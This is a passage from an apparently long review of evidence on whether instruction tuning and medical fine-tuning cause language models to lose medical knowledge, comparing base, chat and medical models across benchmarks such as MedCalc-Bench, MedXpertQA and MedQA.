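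The results by category suggest that varied guessing helped the base models. Many of the risk, severity and diagnosis tasks ask for a clinical score that is a small whole number, so 20 different attempts have a good chance of including the right one. Without examples, the base model won 23 of 24 comparisons in those three categories and 21 of 32 in the other four (laboratory values, physical measurements, dates and dosages). The base Qwen3-0.6B, the smallest model in the study, got only 5% of the date tasks right but 93% of the diagnosis tasks, more than any tuned model, including the trillion-parameter Kimi-K2. A model that small is unlikely to know more about diagnostic scores than Kimi-K2 does.

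Errors in the benchmark add to the problem. An automated audit in *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (2025) flagged 279 of the test set's 1,047 reference answers (26.6%) as likely errors. A model that answers one of these questions correctly is marked wrong, and a model that makes 20 varied attempts has more chances to match the mistake.

A calculation task also tests more than recall. *MedCalc-Bench Doesn't Measure What You Think* (2026) divides the work into three steps: finding the right values in a patient's notes, recalling the formula or scoring rules, and doing the arithmetic. An error in any step makes the final answer wrong, so a tuned model could get kidney function wrong because it failed to recall the formula or because it used the creatinine level from the wrong admission. Giving the formula to both the general and tuned models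 would help separate these cases. If the tuned model then caught up, its earlier errors were probably failures of recall.

The prompt affected scores more than tuning did. The tuned Kimi-K2 scored 38.01% when asked for an answer directly and 70.11% when told to think step by step. The weights were the same in both cases, yet this 32-point difference is about five times the 6.11-point gap between the tuned model and its base. The prompt also had a large effect on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, where the tuned Kimi-K2 scored 67.63% without examples and 95.83% with eight, so the lower score did not mean the model had lost the ability to do school arithmetic.

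On MedCalc-Bench, however, adding an example to the prompt did not help the tuned models overtake their base models. With one example, the tuned versions of Qwen3-8B and DeepSeek-V3.1 went from leading their base models to trailing them, and the only tuned model still ahead was Qwen3-0.6B, whose base score is doubtful. The base models' advantage is therefore not limited to prompts without examples. But the sampling methods still differed, so these results support only the conclusion that base models can often reach a correct clinical calculation if they get 20 varied attempts and someone else picks out the right one, which is help that a clinician who asks a question once does not have.

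### Losses behind an improved average

Both Munjal and colleagues and Nori and colleagues report only total scores. Harmon and colleagues tracked individual questions, using the chance-adjusted measure of forgetting described earlier. They had five pairs that started from a general base model. The table shows the percentage of questions that each model stopped or started answering correctly after tuning, corrected for guessing.

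| Model | Science and technology: lost | Science and technology: gained | Knowledge: lost | Culture: lost | Mathematics: gained | All categories: lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 6.5 | 11.4 | 6.8 | 11.7 | 18.9 | 8.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 5.4 | 11.9 | 15.0 | 16.5 | 19.0 | 8.2 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 4.5 | 10.4 | 23.4 | 14.0 | 17.8 | 8.0 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 4.4 | 9.5 | 15.3 | 15.2 | 15.9 | 6.7 |
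| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.9 | 15.1 | 20.6 | 25.3 | 19.3 | 10.8 |

Harmon and colleagues describe the forgetting as low to moderate, and highest in culture and knowledge, and conclude that larger models forget less. Qwen2.5's overall forgetting fits that conclusion, falling from 8.5% to 6.7% as model size increases. But in the knowledge category, the 32-billion-parameter model lost more than twice as many answers as the 3-billion-parameter one, so developers cannot assume that a larger model will forget less in every category.

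The category names can be misleading. "Culture" consists of two tasks, one about sports and one about recommending films. "Knowledge" combines general facts with reading comprehension and counting objects, so a 23.4% loss in that category is not an estimate of how much medical knowledge a model would lose.

Harmon and colleagues did not report a separate result for medicine. They put subjects such as anatomy, clinical knowledge, medical genetics and professional medicine into "science and technology", along with astronomy, marketing and computer security. In that category, all five tuned models gained more correct answers than they lost, but the losses were still 6% to 14% of the answers the base models got right other than by guessing. Gains in physics or computing could hide a larger loss in medicine, or medicine could have done better than the average. Harmon and colleagues planned to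 release their question-by-question records, which would let others calculate the medical figure.

Harmon and colleagues' method favours the tuned models, whereas that of Munjal and colleagues favours the base models. Most of the science and technology questions come from MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam on which the tuned models could reason before answering but the base models could not. Some of the gains may therefore come from the reasoning, which may also hide some losses. Harmon and colleagues attribute the gains largely to better elicitation of knowledge already in the base models.

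Random variation also accounts for some of the losses, because the models sampled their answers at a temperature of 0.6. INTELLECT-2, a 32-billion-parameter model in the same study, gives a rough idea of how many. It received further training after it had been tuned, and Harmon and colleagues suspect that this training barely changed it. It lost 1.6% of the science and technology answers and gained 1.5%. If that is mostly noise, noise might explain about a third of the 4.4% that Qwen2.5 32B lost. The smaller models were less accurate and probably less consistent, so noise could explain a larger share of their losses.

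Forgetting also depends on what the developer trains the base model to do. QwQ-32B starts from the same base model as the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 32B, but was trained to reason at length. QwQ-32B lost 2.2% of the science and technology answers, half as many as Qwen2.5 32B, and gained 13.8%. The extra reasoning may have made up for weaker direct recall, but the result is still an improvement for someone who wants a correct answer and can wait for it.

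### Knowledge of population health

Some evidence points against a general loss of accuracy. In *Epidemiology of Large Language Models*, Plečko, Okanović and colleagues (2025) tested whether models can accurately estimate how common various conditions and behaviours are in the United States. In one task, models estimate the share of people with diabetes at each combination of age and income. The correct answers come from large national surveys.

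Plečko and colleagues read the model's probabilities for the answer options directly, so a refusal or an oddly formatted reply could not distort the result. They then measured the distance D between the model's distribution and the real one, and turned it into a score:

Score = 100 × max(1 − D(model) ÷ D(baseline), 0)

The baseline uses no real information about the population. It either gives every answer the same probability or always predicts the more common outcome, whichever is closer to the truth. A model that does no better than this scores 0, and one that matches the survey perfectly scores 100.

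A comparison of five base models with their tuned versions covered 94 tasks, 83 of them about health conditions, health insurance, or drug and tobacco use. In all five families, the tuned model scored at least as high overall as the base model. Tuning raised the scores on a number of individual tasks from zero to above zero. It lowered scores less often, and mainly in the DeepSeek and Gemma 3 families.

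This is a fairer comparison than the one on MedCalc-Bench, but the models knew little to begin with. The best openly available model averaged 17 out of 100 on the 94 tasks under one way of asking and 33 under another. On a subset of 63 tasks, answering with the national average for everyone would have scored 46, higher than any model tested, including OpenAI's GPT-4.1. Models that know so little about these statistics cannot forget much. Scores also stop at zero, so a model already at zero on a task can get worse without its score falling. The result is good evidence that tuning does not damage everything a model has learned about health, but it provides little evidence about well-learned facts, such as which drugs are dangerous together.

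*Tug of Watts* (2026) also reports that fine-tuned Qwen3 models score higher on most medical exam sets than the models it calls "pre-trained". However, those "pre-trained" models may already have been able to converse, in which case they were not base models.

### What these comparisons support

GPT-4 provides the strongest evidence that turning a general model into an assistant can lower its medical accuracy. The base and assistant versions answered the same questions, the scoring ruled out formatting errors, and accuracy fell on almost all of the exams. However, the drop was a few points in one model from 2023, and nobody tested whether the lost answers were still stored in the weights. Flan-PaLM shows that a decline is not inevitable. Developers therefore need to test an assistant against its own base model to find out whether it has lost medical accuracy.

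Outsiders often cannot run that test because it requires the base model, which developers do not always release. Microsoft, for instance, withheld the base version of Phi-4 over safety concerns, so Plečko and colleagues had to leave Phi-4 out of their comparison. Hospitals that buy access to a closed model also cannot run the test, and only the developer can tell them what medical knowledge the model had before instruction tuning.

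## Do models fine-tuned for medicine lose answers their parent got right?

Some medical models do lose answers their parent got right, even when their overall scores barely change. Agha and Anwar found that each of their five medical derivatives of Qwen3.6-27B lost more than 200 of the parent's correct answers on a test of 2,450 questions. The losses remained after several checks for scoring errors, but it is less clear how many occurred because the model had forgotten a fact.

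### One parent and five derivatives

Agha and Anwar tuned the parent with LoRA, a method that adds small matrices to a model and trains only those, leaving the original weights fixed. Each derivative went through its training data once and learned to imitate examples of medical reasoning. The derivatives differed mainly in the examples:

- A learned from short examples from nine sources. Agha and Anwar repeated some of these to give them more weight: clinical cases eight times, and guidelines and drug interactions three times.
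- B learned from long examples. About 74% were the parent's own reasoning on questions it had answered correctly, and 26% were clinical cases.
- C used the same two kinds of example as B, in equal shares.
- D used B's mixture with a scaling factor four times as large, which strengthens the effect of the added matrices.
- E learned from short examples written by experts, without A's extra weighting.

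Before training, the researchers removed 4,015 of the 30,058 candidate examples because these matched or overlapped with test questions, and a fine-tuned model could have raised its score by memorising them. They then tested every model on MedXpertQA, with the same scoring program and no randomness in the output.

| Model | Accuracy (%) | Lost | Gained | Turnover (%) | Retention (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
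| Parent | 43.76 | – | – | – | – |
| A | 26.90 | 566 | 153 | 29.3 | 47.2 |
| B | 41.67 | 216 | 165 | 15.6 | 79.9 |
| C | 41.35 | 218 | 159 | 15.4 | 79.7 |
| D | 42.20 | 242 | 204 | 18.2 | 77.4 |
| E | 41.67 | 211 | 160 | 15.1 | 80.3 |

Four derivatives scored within 2.41 points of the parent, but each changed the outcome on 15.1% to 18.2% of the questions. D came closest to the parent's score, so a developer choosing among the four by score alone would pick it, even though it changed the most outcomes and lost more of the parent's correct answers than B, C or E did.

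The parent and B missed partly different questions. The parent alone was right on 43.8% of the test, while at least one of the two was right on 50.5%, which is the score someone would get by always knowing which model to trust.

Model A corrected nearly as many of the parent's wrong answers as B, C and E did, but it kept fewer than half of the parent's correct ones. Its low score therefore comes mostly from losing answers the parent got right.

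### How much could be luck

The parent got most of these questions wrong, so some of B's 216 losses will be lucky guesses that did not repeat. Harmon and colleagues' correction for guessing can be applied to B's results, with ten options per question:

F_chance = (1 − 0.4376) ÷ 9 × (1 − 0.4167) = 3.6%

B lost correct answers on 8.8% of all questions and gained them on 6.7%. Subtracting 3.6 percentage points from each leaves about 5.2% forgetting and 3.1% backward transfer, or roughly 127 questions lost and 76 gained.

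As before, the result depends on how B answers the questions on which the parent guessed. If B also guessed on all of them, it would miss nine in ten of the parent's correct guesses, and forgetting would fall to about 3.2%. If B repeated the parent's guesses, forgetting would stay close to 8.8%.

The same correction lowers A's forgetting from 23.1% to 18.5%, which is still very large. It lowers A's gains from 6.2% to 1.7%, so most of those gains could be luck.

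### Cut-off responses and missing answer letters

Agha and Anwar stopped every response at 8,192 tokens, so some responses may have ended before the model gave an answer. The limit affected D most, cutting off 18.0% of its responses compared with 5.4% of the parent's. D lost 45.9% of the parent's correct answers when its response reached the limit and 17.4% when it did not.

Excluding questions on which either model reached the limit lowers D's turnover from 18.2% to 14.5%. With the same exclusion, turnover is 13.2% for B, 12.8% for C and 14.3% for E. Cut-off responses therefore explain much of the difference between D and the others, but most of the turnover remains. The limit had little effect on A's losses, because only 1.4% of its responses reached it.

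Formatting was a more serious concern for A. The scoring program looked for a phrase that marks the final answer. At least 90% of the responses from every other model contained one, but only 12% of A's did, so the program found most of A's answers in other ways. A clinician read 50 of A's unmarked responses without seeing the correct answers or the program's results, and a second clinician read 25 of those 50. They agreed with each other and with the program every time. With such a small sample, the program could still have misread up to 7% of the unmarked responses, but that is too few to explain a fall of almost 17 points.

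Agha and Anwar recalculated retention for the other derivatives using only the questions on which both parent and derivative gave a single clear answer. Retention was 80.0% for B, compared with 79.9% on the full test, and rose by 2 to 4 points for C, D and E. Formatting errors therefore account for little of these derivatives' loss.

### Why A lost so much

A's median response had about 700 tokens, compared with 3,100 for the parent. A also chose the first of the ten options 16.0% of the time, compared with 10.6% for the parent, which suggests that it sometimes settled on an early option without working through the rest.

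Shorter reasoning may explain part of A's fall. A and B had the same score on 500 questions from MedQA, a much easier exam. Losing a lot of medical knowledge would probably have lowered A's score there too, whereas shorter reasoning would mainly lower scores on hard questions. Length made no visible difference among the other derivatives. E wrote about a third less than B and scored the same, but none of them wrote nearly as little as A. Limiting the parent to 700 tokens would show how much of the loss comes from the missing reasoning.

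It is also unclear what in A's training caused the collapse. E was also trained on short examples but lost far fewer answers, so short examples alone are not enough to cause it. A and E differed in where the examples came from and how heavily they were weighted, and Agha and Anwar did not vary these one at a time.

### The same pattern on easier exams

Agha and Anwar also tested the parent and derivatives A to D on 500 questions each from MedQA and MedMCQA. On MedQA, the parent scored 86.8% and the derivatives scored 83.8% to 84.4%. Each derivative lost 45 to 49 correct answers and gained 30 to 37. On MedMCQA, the derivatives scored from 2.2 points below the parent to 2.2 points above it, with a turnover of 14.2% to 20.6%. None of the differences in accuracy was statistically significant on either exam.

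Two derivatives, B and C, beat the parent on MedMCQA. B improved more, scoring 76.0% to the parent's 73.8%. It correctly answered 41 questions that the parent got wrong, but got 30 wrong that the parent had answered correctly. A developer who reported only the two scores would present B as an improvement, and a hospital that switched to it would not know about those 30 questions.

Lucky guesses by the parent explain less of the loss on MedQA, because the parent got few questions wrong and so rarely guessed. B lost 9% of the MedQA questions, and correcting for guessing lowers that by less than one percentage point. The corrected loss is at least as large as B's adjusted forgetting on MedXpertQA, so a high score for the parent does not mean that the derivative will keep its answers.

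These results are a more independent check than those on MedXpertQA, because Agha and Anwar designed some of their later derivatives after seeing how earlier ones did on that test. They did not use the other two exams in this way, but they also did not record how they chose the 500 questions from each, so the figures may not hold for the full exams.

### Lost facts or unstable answers?

B's gains on MedQA give reason to doubt that every right answer it lost was due to a forgotten fact. B correctly answered 33 of the 66 questions that the parent had missed, but about three-quarters of its training data was the parent's own reasoning, which is very unlikely to have taught B many facts that the parent lacked. More likely, the parent was close to the right answer on many of these questions, and a small change to the model was enough to correct it. If so, the same kind of change could have made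 other answers wrong.

Long reasoning makes this more plausible. The parent typically wrote about 3,100 tokens before finishing, and one different word near the start can lead to a different argument and a different answer. B, C, D and E also had similar turnover once the cut-off responses were removed, although E's training data had little in common with B's. This similarity would be expected if many of the changes came from questions on which the parent was close to evenly split between answers, rather than from each dataset overwriting particular facts.

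Agha and Anwar did not run the controls that would settle this. They did not sample the parent several times on each question to see which of its answers were stable. They also trained each derivative only once, so it is unclear how much turnover varies between training runs.

The comparison also doesn't measure anything the parent lost in its vendor's own post-training. Qwen3.6-27B came out after all three exams, so its training data may include their questions. Some of what the derivatives lost could therefore be memorised test answers, and losing those would matter much less to a clinic than losing medical knowledge.

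Agha and Anwar also compared retention across diagnosis, treatment and basic science, and across 12 body systems, and found no significant difference after correcting for the number of comparisons. Some of the groups had fewer than 130 questions, so they could have missed a moderate loss in one specialty. The test also gives every question the same weight, so forgetting a fatal drug interaction counts the same as forgetting a detail of anatomy.

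The study is therefore strong evidence that medical tuning changes many individual answers, but weaker evidence that it erases facts. The changed answers are a problem for a hospital whether or not facts were erased, because its staff may have tested the parent model and assumed that the fine-tuned model would answer the same questions correctly.

### Seven more parents

Thede, Winzeck and colleagues (2026), in *CapTrack*, tested a wider range of models and abilities. They fine-tuned seven instruction-tuned models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, with 4 to 80 billion parameters, on either legal or medical data mixed with general data. They measured the change on 28 benchmarks covering knowledge, reasoning, instruction following, tool use, refusals, and the length and layout of replies.

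Thede and colleagues report relative changes, so a fall from 50% to 45% counts as −10%. With the same amount and mix of data, learning rate and batch size, instruction tuning lowered average scores by up to about 12.7%, while DPO lowered them by about 2.5%. Thede and colleagues think DPO probably caused less drift because it compares the model with a frozen copy of its parent throughout training. Applying DPO after instruction tuning also reversed some of the damage.

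The 12.7% drift is an average that includes changes such as shorter replies and fewer bullet points, which some users would welcome, so it does not mean that a model answered 12.7% fewer medical questions correctly. The "knowledge" category is also misleading here, because it combines two tests of general knowledge with two of mathematics and two of programming. After instruction tuning on legal data, scores in this category fell by 4.3% for Llama and 11.3% for Gemma, mostly in mathematics and code, and were stable for Qwen.

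A serious change may also not show up in the average. After legal tuning, the largest Qwen model gained 0.4% on MMLU-Pro, a broad knowledge exam, but lost 16.4% on tests in other languages. A similar loss after medical tuning would matter to a clinic with patients who do not speak English.

Thede and colleagues used three tests for medicine. In the first, the model classifies a passage as giving strong medical advice, weak advice or none. In the second, it classifies a passage as describing a cause, a conditional cause, a correlation or no relationship. In the third, the tuned model and its parent answer patients' questions from AskDocs, an online forum, and GPT-4o-mini chooses between their unlabeled replies. The first two columns of results below give the relative change after instruction tuning, and the last two give the share of AskDocs comparisons that the tuned model won.

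| Parent | Judging advice (%) | Judging causes (%) | AskDocs wins after instruction tuning (%) | AskDocs wins after DPO (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 80B | +7.5 | +40.0 | 42.2 | 68.8 |
| Qwen3 14B | +1.6 | +14.6 | 30.4 | 85.9 |
| Qwen3 4B | −10.6 | +25.0 | 35.1 | 79.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +140.3 | +34.2 | 36.7 | 81.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −33.8 | +17.5 | 8.9 | 88.5 |
| Gemma 3 12B | +4.0 | +63.6 | 13.7 | 78.2 |
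| Gemma 3 4B | +3.6 | +349.8 | 13.4 | 78.2 |

Two models got worse at judging advice even though the tuning data included examples of that task. The largest gains probably came from learning the task better, not from new medical knowledge. The smallest Gemma model's score rose by 350%, so it must have started at 22% or less, below the 25% expected from picking one of the four labels at random.

After instruction tuning, all seven models lost most of their AskDocs comparisons with their parents. This may be partly because the judge preferred longer replies regardless of accuracy. In the legal experiments, instruction tuning made the replies of Llama and Gemma much shorter, and three of the four models from those families have the lowest AskDocs results. DPO had an advantage on this test because its training data included preferences between AskDocs replies.

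Because none of these tests requires a model to recall a fact such as a drug interaction, they provide little evidence about whether medical tuning makes it forget medicine. They do provide good evidence that tuning can change how a model behaves towards patients. Thede and colleagues also found that using LoRA, or merging a tuned model with its parent, reduced the drift but lost some of the benefit of tuning.

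### Earlier comparisons between medical and general models

Researchers doubted the value of medical tuning before anyone counted individual answers this way. In *Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models*, Jeong, Garg and colleagues (2024) compared seven medical language models with the models they came from. For each combination of model and exam, they repeatedly resampled the questions to test whether the difference was larger than chance would explain. With three solved examples in the prompt, the medical model did significantly better in 12.1% of the combinations and significantly worse in 38.2%, with no significant difference in the rest.

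Jeong, Mani and colleagues (2025), in *The Limited Impact of Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models*, added three more medical models and a set of tasks based on real clinical notes. On those tasks, again with three examples, the medical models won 26.7% of the comparisons and lost 56.7%.

Dorfner, Dada and colleagues (2024), in *Biomedical Large Languages Models Seem Not to Be Superior to Generalist Models*, tested medical models on case challenges from two medical journals. The smaller medical models did especially badly. OpenBioLLM-8B, a medical version of Llama 3, correctly answered 30% of the cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, while the general Llama-3-8B-Instruct correctly answered 64.3%.

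OpenBioLLM-8B was built from the base version of Llama 3, not from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and never had Meta's instruction tuning, so that gap does not measure forgetting. Dorfner and colleagues compared every medical model with a general model that could already converse, regardless of which version the medical model was built from. The table lists the general models they chose alongside the parents that Jeong and colleagues identified. "Instruct" or "Chat" in a name means that the model was already instruction-tuned. The last column gives the share of medical knowledge tests that each medical model won and lost against its parent, with three examples in the prompt.

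| Medical model | Parent | General model in Dorfner and colleagues | Won / lost against parent (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBioLLM-70B | Llama-3-70B-Instruct | Llama-3-70B-Instruct | 30.8 / 0 |
| OpenBioLLM-8B | Llama-3-8B | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 7.7 / 30.8 |
| Clinical-Camel-70B | Llama-2-70B | Llama-2-70B-Chat | 0 / 36.4 |
| Med42-v1-70B | Llama-2-70B | Llama-2-70B-Chat | not counted |
| Meditron-70B | Llama-2-70B | not tested | 0 / 30.8 |
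| Meditron-7B | Llama-2-7B | Llama-2-7B-Chat | 0 / 76.9 |
| BioMistral-7B | Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.1 | Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 | 46.2 / 0 |
| BioMedGPT-LM-7B | Llama-2-7B-Chat | not tested | 0 / 92.3 |

Jeong and colleagues did not count Med42's results on these tests because its developers had trained it on the same sets of exam questions. Of the models in the table that Dorfner and colleagues tested, only OpenBioLLM-70B was compared with its actual parent. The choice of comparison model can matter a lot. BioMistral-7B never did significantly worse than its parent on Jeong and colleagues' knowledge tests, but in Dorfner and colleagues' study it scored 27.9% on cases from the *Journal of the American Medical Association*, compared with 52.1% for the later version of Mistral. The two studies also used different questions and prompts, so the change of version may not explain the whole difference.

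The table also mixes models trained in different ways. Meditron, BioMistral and BioMedGPT-LM had medical pretraining on research papers, in some cases with clinical guidelines, while Clinical-Camel's data included general conversations and exam questions. OpenBioLLM's developers did not disclose their data. Most of these losses therefore cannot be attributed to instruction tuning.

### Better prompts and larger models

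Such results may arise because the medical models need a better prompt. To address this, Jeong and colleagues searched up to 110 combinations of prompt format and solved examples for each model separately. Even small changes to the prompt mattered. On one exam, the best format for Clinical-Camel differed from the best format for its parent mainly in the punctuation around the words "Question" and "Answer".

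Choosing prompts fairly made the medical models look worse. Jeong and colleagues compared models on medical knowledge, with no solved examples in the prompt. When they gave both models the prompt that suited the medical one and ignored statistical uncertainty, the medical models won 74.2% of the comparisons. When they chose a prompt for each model separately and counted only statistically significant wins, the medical models won 9.0%. Developers who tested only with the prompt that suited their own model could easily have reported a gain that did not exist.

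The medical models lost fewer comparisons when they could answer only with a letter. Jeong and colleagues normally let the models write freely and marked a reply wrong if it matched more than one option. When they restricted the output to the option letters, the share of knowledge comparisons that the medical models lost fell from 34.8% to 14.6% without examples, and from 38.2% to 14.6% with three. More than half of the apparent losses therefore came from unusable answers, or from differences too small to detect in the restricted format.

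Further training eliminated the remaining cases where a medical model did significantly worse than its parent on knowledge tests. Jeong and colleagues fine-tuned both models in each pair on an exam's training questions and then tested them on new questions from the same exam. On average, the medical models were 1.6 points more accurate than their parents. The knowledge behind any answers they had lost was either still stored or easy to relearn. The training questions may have supplied some missing facts, so this is weaker evidence that the knowledge was still stored than a test that withholds the answers would give.

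Larger models narrow the gap too, but only on some tasks. On the two sets of journal cases, OpenBioLLM-70B scored 66.4% and 74.1%, close to its parent's 65% and 74.6%. Dorfner and colleagues also had both models assign diagnostic codes to hospital discharge summaries. About 94% of the parent's codes were valid, compared with 74% of the medical model's. On questions about information missing from a patient's record, the parent scored 91.7% and the medical model 62.9%.

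Dorfner and colleagues allowed some randomness in the output on these tasks and did not optimise the prompt for each model, which may explain part of the difference. But they compared the medical model with the right parent, and the gaps are large. A hospital that looked only at the multiple-choice cases would have concluded that the medical model was as good as its parent, and might have used it for coding.

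## Does knowledge from medical pretraining survive chat tuning?

Researchers have rarely scored a medically pretrained model and its own chat version on the same questions, which is the comparison needed to find out whether chat tuning erases facts from medical pretraining. The few results are inconclusive. The chat versions usually score higher on medical exams, but largely because the models they were tuned from could hardly answer exam questions at all.

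### Me-LLaMA before and after chat tuning

The clearest pair of this kind is in *Me-LLaMA*, where Xie, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained the 13- and 70-billion-parameter base versions of LLaMA 2 on 129 billion tokens of biomedical papers, clinical notes and general text. They then used LoRA to tune the models on 214,595 instructions and responses. They tested the models before and after instruction tuning, with no solved examples in the prompt. Separately, they fine-tuned the medically pretrained models on each exam's own training questions. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

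| Model size | Test | Medically pretrained | Chat version | Medically pretrained, then fine-tuned on the exam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 billion | MedQA | 0.0 | 42.7 | 49.3 |
| 13 billion | MedMCQA | 0.3 | 44.9 | 55.7 |
| 13 billion | PubMedQA | 26.6 | 70.0 | 80.2 |
| 70 billion | MedQA | 28.1 | 52.3 | 62.3 |
| 70 billion | MedMCQA | 44.7 | 53.9 | 64.3 |
| 70 billion | PubMedQA | 68.2 | 76.8 | 81.4 |

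Chat tuning raised every score in the table. Across all 12 datasets in the study, the larger model got worse only on BioNLI, which tests whether a statement follows from a piece of biomedical text. Its score there fell from 49.9 to 43.6. The prompt contains the text, so the drop probably has little to do with forgotten facts. The smaller model got worse only at summarising research papers.

However, the gains do not show that the medical knowledge survived, because a chat model could lose hundreds of facts and still outscore the model it was tuned from if that model rarely gave a readable answer. Random guessing would get at least a fifth of the MedQA questions right, so a score of zero means the scoring program could not find the answers. Xie and colleagues checked by hand and confirmed that the program had missed the smaller model's true performance because the model did not follow the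 instructions. After fine-tuning on exam questions, the same model scored 49.3%. Some of that may be new learning, but much of the knowledge was probably there already.

The chat versions score 5 to 11 points below the models fine-tuned on the exams, but practice on similar questions raises scores, so this gap does not measure forgetting. A fairer test would fine-tune the chat version on the same exam questions, much as Jeong and colleagues did with other medical models and the models they were built from. Xie and colleagues also included medical material in the instruction data, such as 34,000 flash cards, so tuning may have taught the model some facts while erasing others. They published only total scores, which cannot separate the two effects.

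Other pairs of medical models from before and after chat tuning are hard to find. In a December 2024 revision of their paper, Xie and colleagues named PMC-LLaMA as the only earlier model to combine continued medical pretraining with instruction tuning, but its published scores from before and after tuning are not comparable.

### How much did medical pretraining add?

Medical pretraining does not always store knowledge that chat tuning could later erase. *MedLLM* (2026) describes a very small model, with 0.1 billion parameters, whose perplexity on medical text (a measure of how poorly it predicts that text) halved during medical pretraining. Yet the model answered only 27.9% of MedMCQA questions correctly, where guessing would give 25%.

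Testing models without examples can exaggerate how much medical pretraining added. On MedQA, the 70-billion-parameter LLaMA 2 scored 0.5% without examples and Me-LLaMA scored 28.1%, an apparent gain of almost 28 points. After both were fine-tuned on the exam, they scored 59.8% and 62.3%, a gain of 2.5 points. Most of the larger gain therefore came from giving answers that the scoring program could read.

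Xie and colleagues also compared several medically pretrained models with general base models to see whether medical pretraining itself causes forgetting. This comparison does not involve chat tuning. The table shows accuracy in per cent, with the general model first.

| Medical model | General model | MMLU | MedQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| PMC-LLaMA 7B | LLaMA 7B | 50.1 → 47.4 | 29.8 → 27.7 |
| PMC-LLaMA 13B | LLaMA 2 13B | 57.0 → 54.0 | 46.7 → 45.6 |
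| Meditron 7B | LLaMA 2 7B | 54.0 → 52.8 | 42.8 → 47.9 |
| Meditron 70B | LLaMA 2 70B | 69.2 → 67.8 | 59.8 → 60.7 |
| Me-LLaMA 13B | LLaMA 2 13B | 57.0 → 58.0 | 46.7 → 49.3 |
| Me-LLaMA 70B | LLaMA 2 70B | 69.2 → 71.2 | 59.8 → 62.3 |

Meditron improved on MedQA but declined on MMLU, the broad exam, while PMC-LLaMA declined on both. The MMLU declines are more reliable because that exam has 14,042 questions. MedQA has only 1,273, so a change of one or two points could easily be due to chance.

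The MedQA figures for the 13- and 70-billion-parameter models match the scores after fine-tuning on the exam, and Xie and colleagues took Meditron's figures from its developers' paper. PMC-LLaMA's decline is especially doubtful because Wu and colleagues found a small gain. They also scored the original 7-billion-parameter LLaMA 15 points higher than Xie and colleagues did, so the test procedure affected the scores far more than the medical pretraining did. Wu and colleagues described LLaMA as their starting point, so the 13-billion-parameter version may not be based on LLaMA 2.

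Xie and colleagues attribute Me-LLaMA's better results to its training mixture, which had a 4 to 1 ratio of medical to general text, compared with 19 to 1 for PMC-LLaMA and 99 to 1 for Meditron. General text may well help, but the ratio cannot be the whole explanation, because Meditron had the smallest share of general text and still lost less on MMLU than PMC-LLaMA did.

### MedGemma and the X-ray reports

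Google released pretrained and instruction-tuned versions of its 4-billion-parameter MedGemma model. According to the *MedGemma 1 model card*, the pretrained version scored 29.5 at writing chest X-ray reports and the instruction-tuned version scored 21.9. The metric, RadGraph F1, compares the findings in a model's report with those in the radiologist's original. For a larger MedGemma model, the score fell from 27.0 to 21.3.

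In the *MedGemma Technical Report* (2025), Google attributes the lower scores to style. Google says the pretrained model could imitate the test reports because it had learned from others in the same collection, whereas the instruction-tuned model wrote more like the general Gemma 3. This explanation is plausible but untested. A radiologist judged that 81% of the pretrained model's reports would lead to the same clinical decision as the original report or a better one. The same review of the instruction-tuned model's reports would show whether it had missed findings or only worded them differently.

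MedGemma's higher exam scores cannot show whether knowledge from medical pretraining survived chat tuning. The pretraining stage added medical images with accompanying text, but text-only medical data was added only in post-training. The 27-billion-parameter text model skipped the medical pretraining stage. Google did not publish exam scores for the pretrained version, and they would reveal little about knowledge from medical text anyway. The newer MedGemma 1.5 comes only in an instruction-tuned version, according to Hugging Face's *MedGemma 1.5 model card*, so outsiders cannot compare it with a pretrained version.

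### Medical models that do not follow instructions

Conversely, medical training can make a model worse at following instructions even as it keeps or gains medical knowledge. This is different from a model never having learned to follow instructions.

Meditron-7B was pretrained on medical text but not chat-tuned. In *Prompt Sensitivity and Answer Consistency in Small Open-Source Language Models*, Hariprasad (2026) gave the model 200 questions from each of three medical tests, with every question worded in five ways. Meditron-7B gave no valid answer in 22.8% of its responses on MedQA, 22.4% on MedMCQA and 99.0% on PubMedQA. The highest rate for any of the four instruction-tuned general models was 10.5%.

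Meditron-7B got 4% of the MedQA questions right when they were worded exactly as in the dataset, but 26.5% to 30.5% with the other four wordings. Most of its invalid MedQA answers therefore probably came from a single wording. Hariprasad also stopped each response after 10 tokens, which penalises a model that writes a few words before answering. Meditron-7B was built from the base version of Llama 2, which had no instruction tuning either and was not tested. The failures therefore show that medical pretraining did not teach the model to follow instructions, but they do not show that it removed an ability the model already had.

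The model in *A Language Model for Pediatric Occupational Therapy Documentation* (DiMaio, Tuinstra and colleagues, 2026) does seem to have lost its ability to follow instructions. The researchers wanted a model that could turn a therapist's rough notes into a formal progress note. They started from Llama 2 7B Chat, which could already follow instructions, and continued next-token training on 25,164 old progress notes. The model got better at predicting such notes, as its training loss fell from 2.5 to 1.4, but it began to ignore instructions. Its notes were worse than the original chat model's. They were too short, left out important details and misrepresented what the therapist had written.

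Models with this training also added stock phrases, often writing that staff had taken COVID-19 precautions when the therapist's notes mentioned none. DiMaio and colleagues suspect that the training data were too uniform, because they contained only finished notes and no instructions.

The evidence is informal, since the research team judged the outputs themselves. The published loss figures don't help much, because one model with the extra pretraining has exactly the same results as its counterpart without it, including the running time. But the parent model could follow instructions, so this is better evidence of a loss than Meditron-7B's failures. For the pilot with ten therapists, DiMaio and colleagues used a newer model, Llama 3 8B Instruct, without the extra pretraining. After fine-tuning on pairs of rough and finished notes, this model still responded to instructions about headings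 and length.

Fine-tuning on medical data can also weaken a model's ability to follow instructions. *MeditronFO* (2026) reports on six models fine-tuned for medicine. Average medical exam scores rose clearly for three of them and barely changed for the others. Four of the six lost between 17.6 and 31.4 points on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions that a program can check. One of those four was Gemma-3-27B, whose medical average changed by only 0.58 points.

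### A strict test of answer format

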